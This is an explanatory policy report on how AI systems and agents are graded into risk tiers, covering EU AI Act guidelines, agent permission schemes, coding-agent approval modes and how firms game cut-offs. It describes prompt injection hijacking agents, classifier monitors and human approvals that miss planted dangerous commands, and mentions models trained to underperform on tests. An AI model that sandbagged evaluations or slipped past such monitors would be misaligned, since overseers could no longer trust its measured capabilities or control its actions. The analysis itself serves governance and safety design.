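The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page, gives 23 July as the deadline for comments and still presents the guidelines as a draft. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable for adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the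 July amendments and quotes the old definition of a safety component, but its explanation of "safety function" closely resembles the one that legislators adopted.

Even so, the draft is the best available evidence of how the Commission would respond to avoision, which means following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

It reads the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For instance, "improving" a person's work means refining it without changing the outcome, so software that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one does not count. A preparatory tool may give a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions but not recommend what to do in the case.

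A system does not qualify for an exception just because a person is involved. The European Commission says that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and matters only as evidence that its task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but in practice employers may exclude "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files.

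I expect this rule to matter more than any other in the draft, because human review is the easiest feature to add on paper. The drawback is that a careful review process doesn't lower a system's classification, even though it may greatly reduce the harm. Human oversight is instead a duty that follows from being high-risk, which avoids the circularity in Canada's mitigation deduction.

Splitting a system into parts does not keep it out of the high-risk tier either. Suppose a vendor sells one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with a job advertisement, and a third that sorts the results. The first module might be exempt on its own, but if the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission would judge all three together as parts of a high-risk system. The law firm Freshfields notes a limited exception for genuinely separable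 components that do only procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The draft applies the same principle inconsistently to AI agents. One passage covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the second passage would make an interview scheduler high-risk if a hiring agent used it, although the draft elsewhere gives interview scheduling as a standard example of an exempt task. The first passage is more sensible, and the final guidelines should specify which one applies.

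Disclaimers have limited force because Article 3 of the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the provider presents a system there as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. For example, terms of service that forbid hiring decisions do not help a provider whose advertisements show the product choosing candidates.

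A consistent exclusion can still work. If a company consistently keeps recruitment out of all its materials, and an employer repurposes the product to rank applicants, the employer takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then give the employer documents and technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A thorough exclusion therefore frees the original provider from both the provider's duties and the duty to help, and leaves the employer to meet demanding technical duties without help from the people who built the system.

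National authorities can re-examine a classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system in order to circumvent the rules. That fine depends on the provider's intent, which is hard to prove when an exemption uses a phrase as vague as "narrow procedural task".

### How many systems companies can classify

Most available studies of real systems predate the final Act. In March 2023, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, which examined 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as lower-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

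Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, had computer scientists and lawyers classify AI products and projects from a German database. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of them, and too found provisions that were often hard to apply. In an appliedAI survey from December 2022, a third of 113 European AI start-ups expected their own systems to be high-risk, whereas the Commission had estimated 5% to 15% for the market as a whole.

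None of these samples represents all AI systems, and start-ups' expectations may differ from how their systems would actually be classified. All three studies also used drafts of the Act that lacked the final Article 6(3). The studies are good evidence that categories can be as hard to apply as grades, but they don't reliably show how many systems are unclear today. The new exemptions and the Commission's worked examples should settle many simple cases, such as interview scheduling. But the exemptions also add terms to dispute, because a company now has to decide whether its use is on the list and whether its task is "narrow" or "preparatory".

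### The case for and against self-classification

Under *self-classification*, the provider decides whether the exemption applies, and nobody has to approve the decision before the product goes on sale. More than a hundred civil-society organisations called this a dangerous loophole in an open letter in September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating. They objected that the companies with the most to gain from a lower tier would decide whether they belonged in it. They wanted a return to the 2021 rule, under which a listed use was always high-risk.

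That rule would be much harder to game, but it would also make software that emails applicants an acknowledgement high-risk if its use counted as recruitment. Defenders of the exemption argue that duties should be proportionate to risk. The duties for high-risk systems make sense for a tool that decides who gets an interview, but very little sense for one that finds a free hour in two calendars. Imposing them on both would make companies spend money on paperwork that protects nobody, and would give regulators more files to read and less time for dangerous systems.

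Both arguments are sound, so the practical question is how closely to check providers' claims to the exemption. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed that a provider claiming an exemption should notify its national authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act instead requires documentation and registration. Prior notice would catch more errors, but only if authorities had enough staff to read the notices. If a regulator let most of the deadlines pass without reading them, weak claims would appear to have been approved.

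Registration takes less work and still creates a record. An authority can search the database for hiring tools whose providers claim they are preparatory, and ask for the assessments behind those claims. The proposal to abolish registration mattered more than its small administrative saving suggests, because without an entry, an authority would often not know that a provider had claimed an exemption. With the shorter form, authorities can still find these claims, but it is harder for outsiders to spot a weak one.

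### A proposal to grade scenarios

Other critics object to the categories themselves. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue that these are too static, because a system's risk depends on the situation in which people use it. They borrow a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that divides risk into *hazard* (the source of harm), *exposure* (who or what is within its reach), *vulnerability* (how easily they suffer harm) and *response* (what people do to reduce the risk). Each has its own drivers, and the drivers can reinforce or weaken one another.

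An assessor would apply the framework to a concrete scenario. A tool that ranks applicants for summer jobs at one shop, where the manager interviews everyone regardless of rank, has low exposure and a strong response. The same tool has high exposure and a weak response if a national employment agency uses it to decide which vacancies long-term unemployed people see. The Act puts both uses in the high-risk tier, but the scenario method could put them in different tiers. Novelli and colleagues add a proportionality test, in which the assessor weighs the harm to one value, such as equal treatment, against the benefit to another.

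This approach is closer to what most people mean by risk, but it brings back the problems that a list avoids. Somebody has to grade each part, decide how a strong response offsets a high exposure, and repeat the work when the scenario changes. A provider that does this work itself has several more judgements it can slant in its own favour. A regulator can usually establish whether a product ranks job applicants, but two honest experts may disagree about how vulnerable those applicants are.

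Novelli and colleagues suggest that their method could help judge whether a risk is "significant" under the Act. The Commission's draft leaves little room for that in Article 6(3), since it allows no assessment of significance beyond the four conditions. The method would fit better in Article 7, which requires the Commission to compare the risks of a new use with those of existing ones and lists eleven factors but gives no way to combine them.

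## Permission grades for AI agents

A hiring tool has one tier under the EU AI Act because it has one purpose. An AI agent may do dozens of jobs in a day, some far riskier than others, so some companies grade its actions instead. A *permission grade* is a tier that sets what an agent may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden.

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, uses three such grades for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes them:

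| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it, subject to later audits |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between programs | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Choosing a tier still takes judgement. For example, granting an access request usually changes somebody's permissions, so the request could arguably belong in Tier 1 or Tier 3.

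### Autonomy and reach

Most schemes for grading agents use some of these six factors: autonomy, tools, access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, reversibility, and reach (how much of the world the agent can affect).

Autonomy and reach can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little reach. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more reach and less autonomy.

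Reversibility is also a separate factor. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Requiring a person's approval may stop a bad email from being sent, but it doesn't make a sent email easier to take back.

A designer could add up points for these factors, as OWASP's planned score for agents does in part. The four schemes below handle them differently.

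### A ladder of user roles

Feng and colleagues grade only autonomy, using five levels named after the user's role. They give the example of a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy, and show how the same agent, with the same model and tools, could handle that request at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent helps on request |
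| L2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The level is therefore a design choice, so even a very capable agent can operate at L1. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate the certificate.

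The proposed test for an agent's level partly measures ability, so it fits the idea of a permission grade less well. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a pass mark. The amount of involvement it needs determines its level. If the evaluator raises the pass mark from 70% to 90%, an unchanged agent may need more help and end up at a lower level, even though it is just as free to act alone.

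An agent's level on the ladder also indicates little about how much harm it could do. The calculator agent could be at L5 while an agent with access to a company's production database is at L4. Feng and colleagues point out that if an L4 agent needs only one simple approval from a user to earn money, its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent that earns money by itself.

The same level name can also mean different things in different ladders. The AI is the consultant at level 2 of an older ladder by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, but the user is the consultant at L3 of Feng and colleagues' ladder. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* avoids this confusion by adopting Feng and colleagues' levels unchanged.

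### Four dimensions without a total

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (their power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They leave the result as a profile and never combine the four grades:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
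| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Without a rule for combining the dimensions, one system clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this test, Claude outranks ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and Waymo's car outranks AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but is less general.

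Efficacy does combine two factors, through a risk matrix. One axis is the agent's impact within its environment. The other is the type of environment: simulated, mediated (where the agent affects the world through people) or physical. The matrix is equivalent to a sum:

efficacy = impact (1 to 3) + environment (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated, 2 for physical)

An agent that can only observe gets a 0 in every environment. An agent with full control of a simulation and one with a small effect on the physical world both get a 3. Factors can offset each other in this way only within this one dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic and accept that its weights may need to change for particular uses.

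A profile becomes a permission grade only when someone attaches duties to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest attaching duties to each dimension separately, much as AI labs' frameworks use separate triggers. Periodic review may be enough at autonomy level 1, while level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override the agent.

### Meta's count of three properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has a narrower purpose. It addresses *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email or web page, contains instructions that hijack the agent. Meta lists three properties:

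- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of them within a session. If it needs all three, it must at least have supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule is a joint condition:

supervision required = A AND B AND C

The reasoning is that to steal data, an attacker needs a way in, something worth taking and a way out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. The agent may also change its pair of properties during a session, as long as the change doesn't make the theft possible.

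The rule gives developers a clear test without weights, but it treats each property as yes or no. An agent that can see one private calendar counts the same for property B as one that can see a hospital's records. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent can change production systems with little human intervention because developers filter out untrusted data. The agent passes, although a bad change could take those systems down. Meta therefore calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security principles.

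### Singapore's list of factors

IMDA covers far more factors and combines them by judgement. Five affect impact: the area of use, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether they can be reversed. Five affect likelihood: autonomy, the complexity of the task, access to external systems, use of an outside provider, and the complexity of the whole system. Access to external systems is on both lists because it can let the agent leak data and let outsiders attack it.

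IMDA gives no scale, weights or cut-offs for these factors. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A bank and a game studio can therefore set different tiers for the same agent. This is sensible, but an outsider can't readily tell whether either graded it too low.

IMDA's guidance on approvals is more definite, suggesting that a person approve irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. This works like an override clause, since irreversibility alone is enough to call for approval.

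### Grading an email agent

An agent might read its owner's private mail, receive messages from anyone and send replies by itself, contacting the owner only when it is stuck, such as when a password has expired. Its developer could make it safer by having it process messages only from trusted senders, or by letting it read everything but only draft replies, which the owner edits and sends.

| Scheme | Original agent | Trusted senders only | Drafts only |
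|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L4 | L2 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Meta | A, B and C: needs supervision | B and C: may act alone | A and B: may act alone |
| IMDA | High impact, raised likelihood; approval before sending | Lower likelihood; approval before sending | Lower impact; the owner already decides what to send |

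Only Meta works through the example of an email agent, so the other rows apply general definitions and are open to argument. Efficacy is the hardest to grade because an email affects the world both directly and through the person who reads it. The efficacy grade of 3 follows Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade for Claude with tools.

Restricting the agent to trusted senders changes its result under Meta's rule but not its level or profile, because neither the ladder nor the four dimensions cover whose messages an agent reads. Meta's rule allows this restricted agent to send email without approval, while IMDA's guidance still points to requiring approval because nobody can recall a mistaken email to a client.

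The drafts-only version lowers the agent's grade under every scheme, though its level depends on what the owner can do with each draft. If the owner could only accept or reject drafts, the agent would arguably stay at L4, which already includes sign-off on consequential actions. Meta would still count it as an AB agent because a person checks each message before it is sent.

The developer could instead remove access to private data. Meta's example is an agent in a test environment, which is safe but can't manage anyone's real inbox.

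### Modes in coding agents

In coding agents, users choose much of the permission grade themselves. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for its coding agent, Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated check approves |
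| Auto | Everything, subject to automated checks |
| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

These modes cannot be ranked on a single scale, because "Don't ask" never interrupts the user but permits much less than auto mode. Users and administrators can also add rules that block particular tools in every mode.

When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March, Claude Code asked by default before every file edit and shell command. According to Anthropic, terminal sessions on every plan normally start in auto mode in the latest versions. A second model, the *classifier*, reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or appear to result from hostile content.

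OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for reach and autonomy. According to OpenAI, its *sandbox mode* limits what Codex can do, such as where it can write files, and its *approval policy* sets when Codex must ask for approval. A user can therefore give Codex read-only access to a folder and let it work there without interruption. When Codex needs to leave the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether to allow it, based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact (OpenAI). For its own staff, OpenAI turns this review on and forbids running Codex without a sandbox.

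Anthropic's change of default raised Claude Code's level on Feng and colleagues' ladder. Users used to approve most actions, and now they mainly hear from the agent when it is stuck, which is close to L4. Whether the change made Claude Code more dangerous depends on how well people were reviewing its actions before, so the higher level alone doesn't show that risk increased.

### How people use approvals

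Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users grant more autonomy with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers from this that they still supervise the agent but step in only when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though users also interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety, such as slowness.

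Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. IMDA advises treating a low rate of overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but careful reviewers would also have a low rate if few requests deserved refusal.

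A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether the user catches it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

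People caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Even so, the gap between people and auto mode is large enough to cast doubt on any permission grade that treats a person's approval as a strong safeguard.

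Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users chose the modes themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic had Claude grade almost a million individual actions by customers' agents outside Claude Code, scoring risk and autonomy separately from 1 to 10. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some of the grades look odd. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk, half the score for retrieving patients' medical records, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

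### Why grades do not compose

A company with many agents might hope to grade each one and treat the whole group as no riskier than its highest-graded member. This fails even under a rule as simple as Meta's. Suppose one agent reads outside messages and private mail but cannot send anything, so it has properties A and B. A second agent only sends messages that other agents give it, so it has property C. Each passes separately. If the first can pass text to the second, the pair has all three:

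{A, B} ∪ {C} = {A, B, C}

Even a complete list of each agent's count would not show how many different properties the agents have between them. If two agents each have two properties, they have two between them when both have A and B, but three when one has A and B and the other has B and C. To grade the group, the company has to record which properties each agent has and which agents can communicate.

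Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, which creates a different problem for the ladder. An L1 agent acts only under its user's direction, but that user could be an L5 agent. Both agents' certificates would then be accurate even though no person directed either agent's work.

Combining the properties of connected agents can also overstate the risk. If the reading agent can pass on only one of five fixed codes, it can't send a private letter through its partner. IMDA recommends structured messages between agents and limits on shared memory, partly for this reason. It also advises companies that use the agent platform OpenClaw to prefer several narrow agents to one with unrestricted access. Dividing the work limits what each agent can do, but the benefit depends on controlling the connections between them. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier also checks messages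 to other agents before delivery (Anthropic). The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI similarly take into account the joint purpose of agents' linked actions.

Some effects come from how agents interact and don't follow from any list of properties. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. The two can conflict even though each does its job correctly. According to IMDA, how far groups of agents bring entirely new kinds of risk is still under study.

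Grades for single actions have the same problem over time. Suppose an agent may spend up to $1,000 per order without approval, and an office needs $4,500 of furniture. A single order would need approval, but the agent could place five $900 orders without it. This can happen without anyone intending it, if the agent orders each item as staff ask for it. A $1,000 limit on total monthly spending would require approval for the second order, which would bring the total to $1,800.

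Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, sets a limit of this kind. Before each monthly payroll, its human resources director caps the combined bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. Payments are easy to add up, but small changes to a database have no comparable unit, so a company would have to review the series as a whole. Anthropic couldn't do that for customers' agents in its usage study, because it could see their actions only one at a time. The study's figure of 0.8% irreversible actions therefore doesn't show how often a series of reversible actions led to a permanent result.

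### Deliberate under-grading

Companies have a motive to grade an agent too low. IMDA says the drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels. The lower levels go through a light approval process, while higher levels can require an architecture review and testing, so a team in a hurry would save time by choosing a lower level. But neither IMDA's case studies nor the other schemes compared here include a reported case of a company deliberately under-grading an agent, so deliberate under-grading remains a prediction.

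There is better evidence that users loosen the controls. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, although the company recommends that mode only for isolated environments. At the payroll company Gusto, engineers were growing tired of permission requests and moving towards skipping the checks entirely. These users chose a more permissive setting openly and for convenience, and did not have to misdescribe an agent to get it.

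## Why cut-offs invite gaming, and how to detect and limit it

A company that gets its system into a lower tier saves the cost of the higher tier's duties, and near a cut-off a very small change may be enough. Economists call a jump in cost at a cut-off a *notch*. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) contrasts notches with *kinks*, where the total cost starts to rise at a different rate but doesn't jump. Income tax in many countries has kinks, because someone who earns one euro above a bracket's limit pays the higher rate only on that euro. Most AI classifications have notches, because all of the higher tier's duties apply to a system that barely reaches it.

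### The notch in numbers

Suppose a rule puts every system with a capability score of 100 or more in the higher tier, where the duties cost €250,000. Each firm has a preferred capability, the score it would choose without the rule. Building d units below that score loses the firm €10,000 × d², so the first unit costs €10,000 and each further unit costs more than the one before.

A firm that prefers a score of 102 can stop just under 100 for about €40,000, which is much less than the cost of the duties. For a firm that prefers 104, stopping there costs about €160,000 and is still worthwhile. A firm that prefers 106 would lose €360,000, so it builds the system it wanted and accepts the duties. In general, a firm gains by stopping just under the cut-off if

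10,000 × d² < 250,000, which means d < 5

If there would otherwise be eight systems per unit of capability, about 40 systems move from between 100 and 105 to just under 100. A regulator who plots the scores then sees a spike below the cut-off (the bunching) and a gap above it.

The distance a firm will move depends on the cost of the duties divided by the cost of the change. Making the duties four times as expensive doubles the distance to 10 units. But if a firm can lower its measured score without changing the system, at a cost of only €100 × d², it will do so from up to 50 units away. A score that is cheap to manipulate can therefore lead to more gaming than expensive duties do.

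Many people do not respond to a notch even when they would clearly gain by doing so. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing a bracket limit raised the tax rate on all of a person's income. With invented rates of 5% up to 500,000 rupees and 7.5% above, someone who earns 505,000 keeps about 467,000, while someone who earns 500,000 keeps 475,000. Nobody should want to earn slightly more than the limit, since earning less would leave them with more money and more free time. Yet about 90% of wage earners in the range just above a limit, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed there, did not move down to the limit.

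People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to make this mistake. If AI companies learn in the same way, gaming could be rare in a rule's first years and become common later. A lack of early gaming would therefore be weak evidence that a cut-off works.

### How the aggregation rule steers the change

A firm with several graded factors also has to choose which grade to lower. The earlier example graded four systems from 1 to 5 for severity, autonomy and people affected. A suggests drug doses, B screens benefit claims, C runs an industrial plant at night and D ranks emergency patients. These are the smallest changes that would take each one out of the top tier:

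| System and grades | Maximum rule (any grade at least 4) | Sum at least 9 | Severity and autonomy both at least 3 | Severity × people at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5, 1, 1 | Severity by 2 | Not in top tier | Not in top tier | Not in top tier |
| B: 3, 3, 3 | Not in top tier | Any grade by 1 | Severity or autonomy by 1 | Severity or people by 1 |
| C: 4, 4, 1 | Severity and autonomy by 1 each | Severity or autonomy by 1 | Severity or autonomy by 2 | Not in top tier |
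| D: 5, 2, 2 | Severity by 2 | Any grade by 1 | Not in top tier | People by 1, or severity by 2 |

Under the maximum rule, an owner who wants a lower tier has to lower every grade that reaches the cut-off. A's owner can do little to reduce severity, because a wrong dose can kill however well the company writes its software. The owner's remaining option is to dispute the grade, so disputes under a maximum rule will probably be mostly about how the highest grades are defined.

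When the grades are added together, the owner can lower whichever one is easiest to lower, even if it has little to do with the danger. For example, D's owner could require a nurse to confirm every ranking. That would lower the autonomy grade, but it would protect few patients if the nurse has ten seconds for each ranking.

Under the joint condition, C's owner can choose which of two factors to change, but the change must be larger. The owner is more likely to choose autonomy, because hiring a night operator is easier than making the plant less dangerous. Whether this reduces the risk depends on how many plants the operator has to watch.

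Under the matrix, D drops to a lower tier if its grade for people affected falls from 2 to 1. Its owner could lower that grade by selling a separately named edition to each hospital, even though just as many patients would depend on the same software.

Weights change these options too. If severity counts three times and the cut-off is 16, D can leave the top tier only by lowering severity by two grades, or by lowering both severity and another factor by one grade each. C can leave by lowering severity by one grade or autonomy by two. A heavy weight makes a factor harder to offset, but it also makes it more valuable to argue successfully for a lower grade on that factor.

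### Six responses to a cut-off

Owners can respond to a cut-off in at least six ways, and only real risk reduction does what the rule's designers wanted.

| Response | Example | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk reduction | C's owner installs an independent shutdown system that limits the damage from a fault | Falls |
| Redesign of the measured feature | A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and stays below a compute threshold | May hardly change |
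| Relabelling of purpose | The maker of a hiring tool calls it a careers assistant | None |
| Splitting | A vendor sells one system as three modules, each below the cut-off | None, or a rise if nobody tests the modules together |
| Shifting the role | A supplier's contract makes the customer legally responsible | None, or a rise if the customer knows less about the system |
| Shading the measurement | An assessor picks the most favourable error rate that the data allow | None |

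Outsiders have trouble telling real risk reduction from redesign that only gets a product under a cut-off, because both change the product. Chipmakers' redesigns around US export limits, for example, raise the question of whether they reduce risk or only avoid the limits. *Buenas Notches*, an article on notches in tax systems, gives the example of awkward motorcycles built to resemble cars because the tax on motorcycles is lower. Such a product can be worse than both a car and an ordinary motorcycle and still be the most profitable one to make.

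Pakistan taxed people as wage earners, at substantially lower rates, if self-employment brought in less than half of their income. Kleven and Waseem found an excess of taxpayers just below that cut-off. Some may have actually moved income between self-employment and wages, and others may have only relabelled it.

For wage earners near the ordinary bracket limits, Kleven and Waseem separated real changes in earnings from misreporting by comparing the income that people declared with the wages that their employers reported, which employees can't easily alter. About two-thirds of the response appeared in both, which suggests that this share was real. An AI regulator could similarly compare the training compute that a developer declares with its cloud provider's records.

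### A taxonomy of avoision for the AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply this adversarial thinking to the EU AI Act. They include a tactic only if it complies with the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and makes economic sense. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, while fines for breaking the law can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have good reason to look for legal ways to avoid the Act's duties.

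The taxonomy sorts tactics by the part of the Act they exploit:

| Part of the Act | Tactic | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human or software "veneer" | A person or a simple rule-based program stands between the AI and the outcome, so the firm argues that the whole is not an AI system |
| Scope | Distance from the EU market | AI outside the EU advises a person outside the EU, whose decision then affects people inside it |
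| Exemptions | Research | A firm labels commercial work as research, and its data or models later leak into products |
| Exemptions | Open source | A firm publishes a model but withholds what others would need to use it |
| Categories | Type of AI | A firm presents an education product as a general-purpose model, which has lighter duties |
| Categories | Level of risk | A developer picks tests that make its model look less capable, or trains it to do badly on them |
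| Categories | Legal role | A customer adapts a high-risk system with written prompts instead of retraining it, to avoid becoming its provider |

Some of these tactics are more plausible than others. Presenting an education product as a general-purpose model looks weaker now than in 2025, because the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat high-risk uses as intended unless the provider consistently excludes them. Relying on a foreign decision-maker would also be hard to defend, because the Act's preamble extends the Act to output intended for use in the EU, specifically to prevent circumvention. Misuse of the research exemption may be harder to police, because a regulator would have to trace a dataset from a laboratory into a product, possibly years later. Yew and colleagues point out that large companies struggle to trace their own data.

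Adapting a system through prompts shows how a legal line can depend on the technique used to change a system, regardless of the effect. A customer who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Retraining the system looks more substantial than giving it a long set of instructions, even if both make it behave in the same way.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act, which was still new. They rely mostly on precedents. Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had properties similar to genetically modified ones but fell outside the EU's rules on genetic modification. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits. They also compare models trained to underperform on tests with Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved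 differently during inspections. Volkswagen's software was illegal, which makes it an awkward precedent for a taxonomy of lawful conduct.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, also expects companies to split or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid thresholds, but gives no cases. Both works establish that companies have opportunities and motives for gaming. The best data on how often people act on such motives come from outside AI.

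### How to estimate bunching

A bunching estimate compares the number of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off with the number expected there if the cut-off did not exist. Researchers cannot observe the expected number, so they infer it from the rest of the distribution.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, did this for cars in Japan, where the fuel-economy target falls in steps as a car gets heavier. Under the old schedule, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, and a car at 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5. A carmaker could therefore ease the target for a car just under the cut-off by 2.5 km per litre by adding a few kilograms.

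The estimate took four steps:

1. Ito and Sallee grouped all the versions of cars on sale from 2001 to 2008 by weight, in steps of 10 kg.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups exactly at the cut-offs.
3. They raised the curve below each cut-off until it covered as many cars as really existed, because the extra cars at a cut-off must have come from somewhere. They assumed that these had come from lighter weights, and no further away than the previous cut-off.
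4. They subtracted the curve from the real count at each cut-off.

At 1,520 kg they found 3.75 times as many versions as expected, an excess of 285. That implies about 389 versions where the curve predicted about 104.

At each cut-off in the old schedule, the number of ordinary cars was 2.1 to 8.5 times the expected number. Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule led carmakers to make about 10% of cars heavier, by 110 kg on average. The assumption in the third step makes this a cautious figure, since some cars may have gained enough weight to pass two cut-offs.

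The most convincing evidence came in 2009, when the government introduced new cut-offs and the spikes moved to the new weights. An engineering reason for building cars of exactly 1,520 kg would not have disappeared when the cut-offs changed.

The added weight worked against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Ito and Sallee put the safety cost at roughly $1 billion a year and about a hundred extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

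### When a rule looks at two factors

The same study includes an unusually direct test of a two-factor rule. In 2009, Japan began offering buyers a subsidy of about $1,000 for any model that met the new fuel-economy target for its weight. A carmaker could qualify a model by improving its fuel economy, making it heavier, which lowered its target, or both.

Ito and Sallee followed 675 car models from 2008 to 2012. Most ordinary cars that gained the subsidy became both more economical and heavier. Kei-cars, Japan's class of very small cars, had targets that hardly varied with weight, and most of those that qualified became more economical and slightly lighter. Kei-cars may have differed in other ways, such as in what their buyers wanted, but the pattern fits the four-system example. Carmakers increased weight, the unintended factor, mainly where doing so lowered the target.

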